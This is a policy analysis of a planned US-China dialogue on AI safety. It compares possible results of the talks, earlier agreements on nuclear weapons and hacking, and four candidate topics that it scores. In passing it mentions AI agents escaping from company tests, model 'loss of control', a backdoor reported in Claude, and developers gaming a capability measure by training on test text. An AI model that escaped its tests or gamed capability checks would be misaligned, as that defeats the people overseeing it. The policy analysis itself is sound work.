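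The official goal for the new dialogue is modest. Both governments describe its purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits" in the September 2026 texts included in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Bessent wanted a little more, telling reporters in New York that the United States sought "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*).

### Six results, from least to most trust

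The table applies six possible results to one topic, AI agents that escape from company tests. The examples are illustrative.

| Result | Example | What each side has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Each side presents published escapes and what its companies learned | The other side will not use the material for sanctions or attacks |
| Shared definitions | One text, in both languages, on what counts as an escape | The other side will keep using the term that way |
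| Parallel action | Each government separately tells its companies to isolate their tests | The other side will not gain a decisive lead from the delay |
| Joint statement | Both presidents affirm that a person must be able to stop any agent | The other side means roughly the same thing and will not disown it |
| Agreed red lines | Neither country tests attack agents on computers connected to the internet | The other side will obey when nobody is watching |
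| Verified limits | Inspectors from each country check the other's test sites | Inspectors will not steal secrets, and their checks will catch cheating |

The order is approximate. Parallel action needs no trust if a measure has few drawbacks and helps the country that takes it. Verified limits come last because a government has to let a rival's inspectors near its most valuable technology and believe that their tools work, even though a government that can check doesn't have to rely on promises.

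A vague joint statement can also require less trust than a frank exchange of information. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also discussed superintelligence but didn't go into what it means. Neither government has to change anything to comply with what they agreed.

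The best result for talks on a topic depends on how the remedy works. Repairing open-source software suits parallel action, because a fix published by one country helps everyone even if the other never publishes one. Parallel action would not work for incident warnings, because the two governments would misread each other's messages unless they first agreed on what counts as a serious incident. A red line on autonomous drones would be easy to write but very hard to check, because a software update could remove the human operator overnight.

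Some Chinese commentary also starts with definitions. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that the two sides first settle what counts as a major risk and what model behavior counts as serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. Agreeing on those consequences would demand much more than an exchange of views. The account is not a government ministry, so its list is only a hint of what Chinese officials might accept.

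Definitions can take a long time. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a two-day meeting in Dubai in November 2025, where more than 30 people worked on a framework for ranking AI risks. They used specific scenarios to understand what each side meant by "loss of control". Experienced participants were still clarifying that term in their thirteenth round, so finance officials are unlikely to settle it in one afternoon during tariff talks.

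### Parallel action and the alternatives

Parallel action means that each government takes steps for its own reasons, without making them depend on the other's. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel" and thinks each country will make the most important decisions internally, out of self-interest. Talks can still help each side build safer systems and see what the other is doing about safety. Without that information, leaders in each country will assume that the other country has abandoned safety to win the race.

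For example, American engineers could explain how they test whether a model can design a new pathogen. Chinese officials could explain how they register models and label AI-generated content, since China has spent four years building detailed rules on AI. Each side would adopt whatever it found useful, with no obligation to the other. Sheehan would want even an adversary to have a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

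Sheehan considers trust between the two governments unrealistic and unnecessary. The Americans don't have to believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but a long technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has really worked on the problem. Such a conversation is a sensible test of knowledge but a weaker test of restraint, because a government can understand a danger well and still accept it to keep up with its rival. Sheehan acknowledges that understanding does not guarantee action.

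There is some evidence that Chinese researchers are working on safety for their own reasons. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI's finding that Chinese researchers published about 60 percent more papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026 than in June 2025. However, publishing papers requires much less sacrifice than delaying a product, so the increase is better evidence of interest in safety than of willingness to hold back development.

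MacCarthy and Schonander endorse Sheehan's idea and want specialists in the two governments to meet regularly and share methods without bargaining. Red lines could come later, once the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. For now, MacCarthy and Schonander don't want the talks to aim even at "shared norms". But they also praise the 2024 nuclear statement as a model for future understandings, and human control over nuclear weapons is a shared norm in the ordinary sense of the term.

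MacCarthy and Schonander contrast their approach with Paul Triolo's. They quote him as proposing a "crisis management mechanism", under which the two governments would define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. They think this is too much to hope for in the next phase of talks.

Some of Triolo's five subjects would probably be harder to agree on than others. A red line against helping terrorists would require neither government to give up much. One on cyber operations would restrict both countries' intelligence agencies, and one on model theft would look to Beijing like an accusation. Planners who like the proposal could therefore try one red line without waiting for agreement on all five.

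MacCarthy and Schonander also present Chris McGuire as wanting the dialogue to aim for agreements that constrain both countries. In his own article, however, McGuire writes that Trump's goal in Beijing should be to create the conditions for an agreement "down the road", not to reach one. He thinks China would refuse meaningful limits now and would probably break any it accepted. He expects a much larger American lead to change that, because Beijing would then fear detection and retaliation.

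| Writer | Result wanted now | Assumption about trust | What would make limits possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Technical exchange without bargaining | Too little exists, but regular contact can build it | Gradual confidence-building |
| Sheehan | Parallel action, with exchanges to support it | Unrealistic and unnecessary | Each country's view of its own security |
| Triolo | Crisis management with red lines | Rivals can agree on some limits without much of it | Fear of a crisis that neither wants |
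| McGuire | A narrow safety dialogue | China will break promises if it can do so safely | A much larger American lead |

Triolo's assumptions in the table are an inference from the proposal.

All four could probably accept a first session on how to test models for a specific danger. They disagree mainly about what such sessions can lead to. MacCarthy and Schonander think regular meetings will eventually make limits possible, while McGuire thinks the two sides could meet for years and get no closer unless the balance of power changed. Planners can't know in advance who is right, so they should choose a first result that would be worth having even if no agreement followed.

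The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further, recommending that the two governments define urgent safety concerns, share research and consider how to pace the development of the most advanced AI. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* would stop sooner. It supports continuous talks and voluntary norms but warns against signing any formal limits.

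R Street Institute relies on the examples of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleship tonnage, and the Biological Weapons Convention. When Japan withdrew from the naval treaty in 1934, the other countries had spent years building their navies around its limits. The Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons program after signing the convention in 1972. R Street Institute expects AI limits to be even harder to check, because AI has no equivalent of tonnage.

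The Soviet case supports this argument better than the Japanese one. Japan left the naval treaty openly, so the problem was recovering after a partner quit, not catching a cheat. Computing power might also serve as a rough equivalent of tonnage, though better training methods would let a country do more with the same amount. Kimmel mentions a scenario, Plan A, in which the US and China declare their computing power and agree to pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel doubts China would accept, because it may see such a deal as covert containment and dislikes the transparency arms control requires.

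### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Kimmel mentions a working group on nuclear command and control that the two governments started the same year.

According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two sides negotiated when and where to announce the principle, not whether to follow it. Each already thought it wise to keep the decision under human control, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The statement also didn't require either government to admit a fault, open a military site or give up a weapon it wanted. This explains why they could agree despite their quarrel in Geneva.

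It is much less clear what the statement prevents. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to check whether a human is in control. The wording also covers only the decision to use a weapon, not the systems that inform it. Suppose an AI warning system wrongly detects incoming missiles, and a president has six minutes to respond. If the president orders a launch, a human has made the decision, but the false alarm may have determined it.

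A more useful next result would be an exchange about the earlier steps in a nuclear decision, such as how each side checks a warning before it reaches the president. Repeating the statement more firmly would not solve this problem. Sun Chenghao's proposal to go through the steps of a nuclear decision one by one would suit such an exchange.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later described progress with China as "a breaking of the seal" on AI. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Sullivan recalls that he advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and that they didn't seem very interested. A joint statement can therefore remain as a principle after the work behind it stops.

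McGuire calls the statement sensible but thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one". He doubts that the two countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military area. The understanding that Bessent announced in November 2026 covers military operations in general, but neither military has clearly given up anything. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying only that a human must be "involved" in major operations, and an officer who approves an AI-written battle plan without reading it is involved.

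### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015, he and President Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of business secrets by hacking. The promise covered only theft intended to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage, so both governments could keep spying for national security.

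This made violations very hard to prove. If Chinese hackers copied the design of an American jet engine, their government could want it for a fighter or an airliner. The files would be the same either way, and only the purpose would determine whether the theft broke the promise. This is why Kimmel calls the agreement unenforceable.

Chinese commercial hacking probably did decline for a time, but it is hard to say how much the promise had to do with it. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a large fall in intrusions by groups based in China. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, and FireEye thought Chinese military reforms and earlier American pressure had contributed. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported within a month of the promise that hackers it associated with the Chinese government were still trying to hack American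 technology and drug companies. In 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. China denies such accusations.

The nuclear statement is no easier to verify than the 2015 promise, but it is probably easier to keep. Neither leader has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, whereas the 2015 promise required intelligence agencies to give up something valuable. Planners considering a joint statement should ask whether each government would behave as promised without one. If so, a statement may be enough, but otherwise the agreement needs a way to detect and penalize violations.

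The wording should also describe conduct that outsiders can observe. In July 2026 Xi called for preventing the "malicious use" of AI, but an agreement that used that phrase would again require one government to judge the other's motives. "Neither government will use AI agents to enter hospital computers" is better because investigators would only have to establish what happened and who did it, though identifying the attacker could still be difficult.

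### Whether talks help a government stall

Some American critics argue that China gains from long negotiations because they postpone changes it doesn't want. Kimmel takes this concern seriously but applies part of it to both countries, since either may want to delay binding rules.

CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concludes that Xi's approach to the May summit appeared aimed at buying time and preventing new tariffs and export controls. This assessment covers the whole summit, so it does not show that China wants to stall on AI. The United States could stall too, since an administration that opposes global rules on AI could point to its dialogue with China whenever other countries asked it to do more.

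Stalling the talks works as a tactic only if someone is putting off action until they finish. If Washington postpones a testing requirement until then, for example, each wasted month delays the requirement further. An unproductive dialogue wastes mainly the participants' time if both governments continue their own safety work. Each delegation should therefore keep a private list of everything its government has postponed because of the talks, since the case for a firm end date grows stronger as that list gets longer.

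Parallel action is a good defense against stalling because neither side has to wait for the other. But because neither government has an obligation to the other, either one can do nothing new and describe its existing policies as parallel action. The two sides could make this harder by reporting at each round of talks what has changed at home since the last one.

A wish for prestige is less worrying and may even be useful, because a president who has announced a dialogue looks foolish if nothing comes of it. In the Brookings podcast, Hass noted that Trump and Xi announced the AI talks in May knowing that they would meet again in September, which created an expectation of progress by then. Officials could use such a deadline to get a permanent contact appointed or a document approved.

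Sheehan thinks the United States should end the talks if Chinese officials are interested only in trading safety measures for looser export controls, because a government that adopts safety measures as a favor will carry them out badly. The same reasoning applies to the United States if it offers safety cooperation only to win trade concessions.

### Signs of progress and failure

A summit announcement is weak evidence of progress. Asia Society argues that unless both countries have agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorize follow-up, approval from the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The best evidence is therefore what officials do between meetings.

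| Intended result | Sign of progress | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Named contacts send documents, and the other side asks detailed questions | Delegates repeat the grievances they raised last time |
| Shared definitions | Agencies in both countries use the agreed text | Each side publishes a different version |
| Parallel action | A government changes a rule or practice and explains it to the other | Neither side can name a change after a year |
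| Joint statement | Both governments publish the same commitment | Only one government reports it |
| Agreed red lines | Each side can describe the orders it gave its own agencies | Accusations begin, with no procedure for examining them |
| Verified limits | Inspectors complete a trial visit | A government refuses access to an agreed site |

By these standards, the record at the end of November 2026 was mixed. The two governments had published nearly identical commitments in September, and neither had disowned them. But Bessent had said he expected the talks to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions, and China's public summary mentioned neither, according to EconoTimes. In October, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Mao referred the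 question to the department in charge, the news site Wallstreetcn reported. Officials may have exchanged documents in private, so people inside the talks could have good reason to be more optimistic than outsiders.

One missed round is not enough reason to drop a topic. Official talks are often postponed, and unofficial ones have made progress after meetings that seemed useless. Planners should find out why the round was missed and whether their contacts still answer messages. If two rounds in a row pass without a meeting or a new date, officials should move on to other work and let a Track II group continue the discussion.

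Repeated grievances are usually a reason to narrow the topic. If sessions on open-weight models twice turn into arguments about Chinese releases, the next one could cover a single method for keeping safeguards in place. Planners can also keep the topic and choose a result that needs less trust. For example, delegations that can't agree on a definition of "loss of control" could each present three cases and explain which ones they would count as loss of control.

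Planners should drop a topic if one side will discuss it only in return for an unrelated concession, or if its delegates keep asking for details that would help them attack the other's systems. They should also drop any topic that no longer needs both countries, for example because each has found its own solution.

A successful exchange may justify seeking a more ambitious result, as in the working group that Kimmel recommends. Before each such step, the two sides should use the results they already have. For instance, they could apply a shared definition of an incident to several real cases and see whether they reach the same answers before negotiating a red line that depends on that definition.

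Writing these conditions down before the first meeting helps because nobody has a result to defend yet. For an exchange on testing methods, each side could agree to name a technical contact within a month, send one document within three months and answer written questions about it within six. If the two sides have done nothing but name contacts after six months, the planners should narrow the exchange to one test before scheduling another round.

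## Four topics taken through every test

This section takes four topics through all seven steps to show how a topic can pass one test and fail the next. The topics are AI-assisted chemical and biological terrorism, flaws in open-source software, reliability standards for commercial AI, and limits on computing power. All ratings and recommendations are illustrative judgments. Importance and feasibility are rated from 1 to 5, as in Kimmel's poll. Feasibility here means the chance that both governments confirm the same written text within a year.

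### AI-assisted chemical and biological terrorism

Bessent's original aim, in May 2026, was a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful AI models. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that officials were worried about criminals and terrorists using Claude Mythos to disrupt the financial system. Bessent's wording also covers chemical and biological weapons, but Lawder's account of the interview does not mention them. The executive order Trump signed the next month also focuses on cybersecurity, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. American planners should therefore confirm that Bessent means to include chemical and biological weapons before they propose the topic to Beijing.

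The item could read:

*Terrorists or criminals who try to make a chemical or biological weapon with a general-purpose AI model: each side explains how developers should measure whether the model helps.*

Its importance rating is 5. In 2025 major developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Neither country can remove the danger alone, because a terrorist refused by one country's models can try the other's. Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, thinks both countries have neglected the biological risk from open-weight models and would gain from managing it together.

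BISI also reports that only 3 percent of 375 AI tools for biology have any safeguards. An item on general-purpose models leaves out these tools, which scientists use for work like developing drugs. This is a serious omission, but the tools need a separate item, because a test of whether a chatbot helps a novice would not suit software that only a trained biologist can use.

Chinese policy on this risk has become firmer since TC260 removed its warning about chemical and biological weapons from a draft standard in 2024. In September 2026, China's AI regulator drew attention to risks at the intersection of AI and biology, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. An earlier issue describes a white paper on the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, apparently the first central government policy document to highlight them explicitly. The same issue mentions a workshop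 on AI and chemical safety held with the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international ban. Xiao notes that the chair's statement at July's World AI Conference in Shanghai supported more cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists.

All this would justify a grade of strong for common ground, although most of it consists of warnings. According to GCSP, Shanghai AI Lab has taken a more practical step. Working with Concordia AI, it requires tests for extreme risks before a model's release. The policy doesn't bind other Chinese developers, but it means Chinese experts can now talk about tests they have run themselves.

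Political sensitivity is low as long as the item covers only terrorists and criminals and leaves out both governments' own weapons research. It would rise quickly if the Americans used the session to demand limits on Chinese open-weight models. The Americans may not need to raise the risk of misuse themselves, since Sheehan and Singer found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models in a Chinese standards roadmap in 2025.

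Biology is harder to discuss than chemistry because officials in each country have suggested that COVID-19 came from the other's laboratories. Chemistry has no comparable dispute, and both countries belong to the OPCW. But biological weapons may be more important, because an engineered disease could spread far beyond the people first exposed. The delegates could work through a chemical example first and then ask what would change for a biological one.

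Delegates can discuss how to measure a model's help without discussing dangerous instructions. Suppose a developer gives two groups of untrained people the same harmless planning task. One group may use the internet, and the other may also use the AI model. If the first group gets 20 percent of the steps right and the second gets 50 percent, the model has added 30 percentage points. Delegates could use invented figures like these to discuss how large a difference should worry a government. They should keep real results and test contents out of the session.

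Specialists can already go further in unofficial forums. NTI and Concordia AI have launched a working group on how to run biological tests of AI models, with experts from organizations in China, the United States, Britain and the European Union. In February 2026, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) reported "significant agreement" on biological risks in recent US-China Track II talks. Their *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026* also called for making it a shared priority to prevent misuse by non-state actors.

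These groups can draft definitions, but they can't decide what a government will do about a dangerous model. The two governments should therefore discuss this topic in Track I talks, using the unofficial groups' drafts. The first question should be "Who in your government decides what happens when a developer cannot rule out that its model would help a novice make a weapon?"

The American delegation might struggle to answer. The US government's review of models is voluntary, yet the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June. The Chinese side would have to choose among a regulator, a standards committee and several ministries. Even an incomplete answer would show who should attend the next meeting, without disclosing anything about any model.

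Officials should seek a shared one-page definition, in both languages, of what it means for a model to help a weapon-maker. This goal scores 3 for feasibility. The former officials in Kimmel's poll gave the broader topic less than an even chance, but a page about measurement would commit both governments to less than a promise to restrict models would. If China does not name a responsible office by an agreed date, officials should leave the topic to the unofficial groups for now.

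### Flaws in open-source software

Anyone can read, use and change open-source software, and American and Chinese companies build their products on the same programs. An AI model can search a program's code for flaws and write a small attack to prove a flaw is real. Somebody then tells the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers. They write a fix, or check one that the model wrote, and publish it for users to install.

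Until users install the patch, anyone who knows about the flaw can use it to attack them. A list of unpatched flaws is therefore as useful to a spy as to a maintainer, and neither government can prove to the other that only maintainers will read it.

The former officials in Kimmel's poll rated this topic as feasible, and both countries' documents support using AI for defense. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Biden's order required the defense and homeland security departments to try using AI to find and repair flaws. In China, Tencent warned about flaws in the open-source platforms that developers use to build AI models, and suggested a library to flag risky components.

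The Treasury has direct experience with this topic, though it is an odd host for many others in AI safety. Lawder reported that Bessent said in May the department was working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed weaknesses in their systems, and would do the same with smaller banks.

The two countries agree much less about who should hear of a flaw first. China's 2021 regulations on security flaws in network products require a product's provider to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days. They also forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organizations or individuals other than the provider. If a repair takes 30 days, Chinese officials could know about the flaw for four weeks before the public does. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw the government has found or keep it for intelligence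 work. Each side has good reason to suspect the other of keeping some flaws for attacks.

In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately warned the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used in software worldwide, which let the foundation's volunteers write a fix. The next month, Reuters reported that China's industry ministry had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

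The table compares three versions of the topic.

| Version | Importance | Feasibility | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange unpatched flaws | 4 | 1 | Maintainers could repair more flaws sooner | Each side would hand the other usable weapons |
| Compare disclosure rules | 3 | 4 | Maintainers could get earlier warnings | Better rules do not repair anything by themselves |
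| Review flaws patched long ago | 2 | 5 | Delegates can use public facts | Most of the lessons are already available |

The first version fails the test for what a topic would reveal, and Chinese delegates might break their own country's rules by taking part. The other two work well together, since delegates could review Log4j as a public case and use it to compare what each country's rules would require today. The combined item gets a 3 for importance and a 4 for feasibility. It probably resembles what the former officials had in mind, since Kimmel mentions a statement of principles.

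The delegates should not discuss recently patched flaws, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what the repair changed, and many users install repairs late. Reviewing only flaws that maintainers repaired at least a year earlier would leave out most of the dangerous cases, but the delegates still should not demonstrate a working attack.

Sensitivity is medium. The Chinese vulnerability database that reported a backdoor in Claude might take part in these talks, so the item should exclude flaws in either country's AI products. If Chinese delegates ask for access to Mythos, the Americans could refuse and still discuss how published fixes reach Chinese users. Bessent could make the subject more awkward because he said in November, according to AsiaOne, that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks.

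Track 1.5 fits best, since maintainers and companies know how repairs happen but officials write the disclosure rules. The first question should be: "May a researcher in your country warn a program's foreign maintainers before telling the government?" The Chinese answer may depend on whether volunteers count as a product's "provider". The talks should aim for parallel action, in which each government publishes guidance that lets researchers warn maintainers immediately. Xiao also wants the two governments to notify each other of AI vulnerabilities, but that would be a later and much harder step.

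If evidence emerges that either government learned of a flaw from a maintainer's report and used it to attack someone, the talks should cover only old, patched flaws until the two sides have dealt with the accusation.

### Reliability standards for commercial AI products

NIST uses "robustness" to mean maintaining performance in varied circumstances, which reliability alone does not guarantee. A transcription program that makes no mistakes in a quiet office is reliable there, but it is not robust if the noise of a passing truck causes it to transcribe words nobody said.

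Common ground is strong on reliability and moderate on robustness. China has detailed testing standards. Siddiqui and colleagues describe one from 2023 under which companies should test against several kinds of attacker, from people who see only a model's answers to people who control its internal workings. They would limit talks on such standards to commercial products, which companies from both countries increasingly sell abroad.

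A common test would probably remove little serious risk, since companies already want their products to work. Importance therefore gets only a 2.

Reliability matters more for AI agents. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99 percent of the time, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the job. It will finish a 20-step job about 82 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, that rises to about 98 percent. The improvement would help a hospital that uses an agent, but it would also help a criminal who uses one to break into the hospital's computers. Delegates can safely compare ways to measure reliability, but explaining how to improve it may also make the other side's agents more capable.

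Limiting the topic to critical infrastructure would make it more important. MacCarthy and Schonander include defective code and mistaken recommendations that could cause catastrophic harm to such systems in their short list of risks for the talks. An item on AI in power grids might deserve a 4 for importance, but it would do worse on two other tests. Engineers would have to describe how their grids work, and the subject is already in dispute. Xiao notes that the United States has restricted imports of Chinese connected power inverters, which convert the output of solar panels into current that a grid can use, on cybersecurity grounds. A session on ordinary commercial products would be less valuable but much easier to hold.

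Siddiqui and colleagues suggest the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as a possible host. The most suitable part of ISO is SC 42, the AI committee it runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission. National standards bodies from both countries already belong to SC 42, which has published documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Many other countries are also members, so the work could continue if Beijing suspended its bilateral talks with Washington. However, an international standard can take years to develop.

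During Trump's first term, NIST was meant to compete with China in international standards bodies, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. The Biden administration created exemptions that let American companies work with Chinese organizations on standards. Companies should check that those exemptions still apply before they send engineers. A voluntary technical standard should be easier to defend in Washington than a global rule, as long as nobody presents it as governance.

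China may be open to an arrangement in which countries recognize each other's test results, so that a company could test a product once and sell it in both the US and China. The researcher Zhou Bowen suggested exploring this at the first meeting of TC260's working group on AI safety in March 2026, according to AI Safety in China. However, reliability and robustness are not named among TC260's priorities for 2026, which do include agent safety and safety guardrails. An item on how reliably agents finish their tasks would probably interest the group more than one on AI products in general.

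Mutual recognition would have little effect on products that one country keeps out for other reasons. The United States has also restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots, so passing a shared test would not get one into the country.

SC 42 should handle this topic, and the official dialogue should spend no time on it. A standards committee doesn't fit neatly into any track, but it is closest to Track 1.5. The first question should be whether laboratories in both countries get the same result when they run the same robustness test on the same product. The laboratories could begin with an open-weight model that both sides can download, so that no company secrets are exchanged. The goal is a shared definition of robustness and a method for testing it. Feasibility gets a 4, assuming both governments would confirm a short text supporting the trial, since the standard itself would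 take longer than a year.

Officials should take over if a reliability failure in a widely used commercial product causes a serious accident. Governments would then have a specific danger to deal with, one that companies' ordinary incentives had failed to prevent.

### Limits on training and computing power

Training an advanced model takes an enormous number of calculations on specialized chips, so governments could base policies on computing power. They could require developers to report any training run above a certain size (a threshold), tell another country how much computing power their own country has (a declaration), or forbid runs above a certain size (a cap).

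According to Siddiqui and colleagues, Biden's order required reports on general models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and on models trained on biological sequence data with more than 10²³, a thousand times fewer. Chinese scholars have drafted laws that might also require registration above a certain level of computing power or capability. But Siddiqui and colleagues graded the two countries' overlap on controls over inputs, including computing power, as weak, and Trump has revoked Biden's order.

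Current proposals go well beyond reporting. Plan A, the scenario that Kimmel mentions, combines declarations with a pause in training by 2029. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). Their proposal is for laboratories, so Chinese companies would have to join separately, and American companies that accepted limits alone could fall behind.

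Importance gets a 5, because a working limit would slow the development of every kind of dangerous ability, including ones nobody has foreseen. Almost everything else counts against including this topic in early official talks.

It is hard to find a limit that treats both countries equally. Suppose the largest American training run uses 100 units of computing power, the largest Chinese run uses 20, and both would otherwise triple every year. If each country freezes at its present level, the United States keeps a five-to-one lead for as long as the agreement lasts, which Beijing would see as containment. If both accept a cap of 100, American growth stops immediately while China can catch up in about a year and a half, and Washington would see that as giving away its lead.

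The limit would also weaken over time. If better methods let developers get twice as much from each calculation every year, a run using 100 units of computation would achieve in three years what takes 800 today. The two sides would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would reopen the argument about relative advantage.

Compliance is also difficult to check because a country's computing power can be abroad. Chinese organizations, for example, rent chips in overseas data centers. A declaration of the chips inside each country would miss these, and counting chips by user would require records from companies in other countries. Inspectors would also need to tell whether a data center was training a new model or running an existing one, preferably without seeing the model itself.

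OpenAI's approach avoids counting chips but needs a measure of model ability. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three words of a text, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. A model choosing among four equally likely words each time would get the same score.

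In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures for this measure and offered to collaborate. He also argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could cheat by training a model on the text that testers will use. Comparing US and Chinese models would be harder still, because models split text into pieces of different lengths, and English scores can't be compared directly with Chinese ones. The testers would need matching texts in both languages that no developer had seen.

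Politics rules out an early official discussion even if the technical problems have solutions. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The day after meeting Xi, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. American negotiators would have no instructions to offer limits on that lead.

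China also has reasons to resist a limit on computing power. A Chinese official could easily see one as an extension of Washington's chip restrictions. Kimmel compares the situation to nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity to avoid negotiating controls from a weaker position. If Beijing sees AI the same way, it may consider limits only after it has caught up, when Washington would probably also find them easier to justify.

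The topic therefore scores 1 for feasibility, is highly sensitive politically, and belongs in Track II. Legal scholars could start with thresholds, which are much less threatening than caps. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that groups such as the dialogue between Yale Law School and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences compare how thresholds and registration work in practice. Engineers could study what a country might prove about a training run. They should first ask what each country could declare that the other could check without seeing the model.

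The group should aim for an exchange of information that ends in a joint technical paper. It could test its method on a small model trained for the purpose, with one team making a false declaration and the other trying to detect it. A failed trial would also be useful, because governments would then have reason not to sign a limit they couldn't check. Participants should avoid sharing real figures for unreleased models or details of how data centers protect their equipment.

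The recommendation would change if Beijing publicly offered to discuss a limit that would bind its own developers. Such an offer would greatly weaken the objection that limits are an American attempt at containment, and officials would need the Track II paper quickly. A reliable method of checking would not be enough on its own to change the recommendation, because the two countries could trust each other's numbers and still disagree about who should stop first.

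### Where the tests conflict

Narrowing a topic can improve how it does on one test and worsen how it does on another. A narrower software flaws topic protects secrets but is somewhat less important. Limiting the reliability topic to critical infrastructure makes it more important but also more sensitive. Planners should therefore repeat all the tests whenever they change a topic's wording.

Common ground and a good channel can also make a minor topic look better than it is. Reliability standards do well on both, but SC 42 can develop them without government officials. Governments should use their rare meetings for work that only they can do, even though officials who want an easy success may be tempted to put reliability standards first.

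The order of the top two topics depends on the scoring rule. Multiplying importance by feasibility gives 15 for terrorism, 12 for software flaws, 8 for reliability and 5 for computing limits. If the feasibility of the terrorism item falls from 3 to 2, which the former officials' doubts could justify, its score drops to 10 and software flaws rank first. A minimum feasibility of 3 would then exclude terrorism. But if each extra point of importance doubles the benefit, and a feasibility of 2 means a 25 percent chance of success, terrorism still ranks above software flaws, with an expected benefit of 1 against 0.75.

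This uncertainty matters less than it seems, because the four topics need different people. Standards engineers and Track II scholars can start work without taking any time from Bessent and He Lifeng. The only real competition is for time at the officials' next meeting, and naming the offices responsible for AI-assisted weapons would take little of it. If either side can't name them, the officials could use the time to authorize the talks on software disclosure.

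| Test | Chemical and biological terrorism | Flaws in open-source software | Reliability standards | Computing limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific item | Measuring whether a model helps a novice make a weapon | Disclosure rules and flaws patched long ago | A common robustness test for commercial products | Declarations about training that the other side can check |
| Common ground | Strong | Strong on using AI for defense, weak on who hears first | Strong on reliability, moderate on robustness | Weak |
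| Importance | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Feasibility of an official text | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Political sensitivity | Low if limits on open-weight models stay out | Medium | Low for ordinary products | High |
| Risk of revealing too much | Low for principles, high for test contents | Low for old flaws, high for unpatched ones | Low for measurement, higher for methods of improvement | Medium |
| Existing channel | Unofficial expert groups; responsible offices not yet named | None dedicated to it | SC 42 | Track II dialogues |
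| Recommended track | Track I | Track 1.5 | Standards committee, closest to Track 1.5 | Track II |
| First question | Who decides what happens to a model that may help a novice? | May researchers warn foreign maintainers before the government? | Do laboratories in both countries get the same result? | What can each side check without seeing the model? |
| Result to seek | Shared definition | Parallel action | Shared definition with a test method | Exchange of information |
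| Fact that would change the recommendation | China names no responsible office by the agreed date | A government attacks with a flaw from a maintainer's report | A reliability failure causes a serious accident | Beijing offers to discuss a limit on its own developers |
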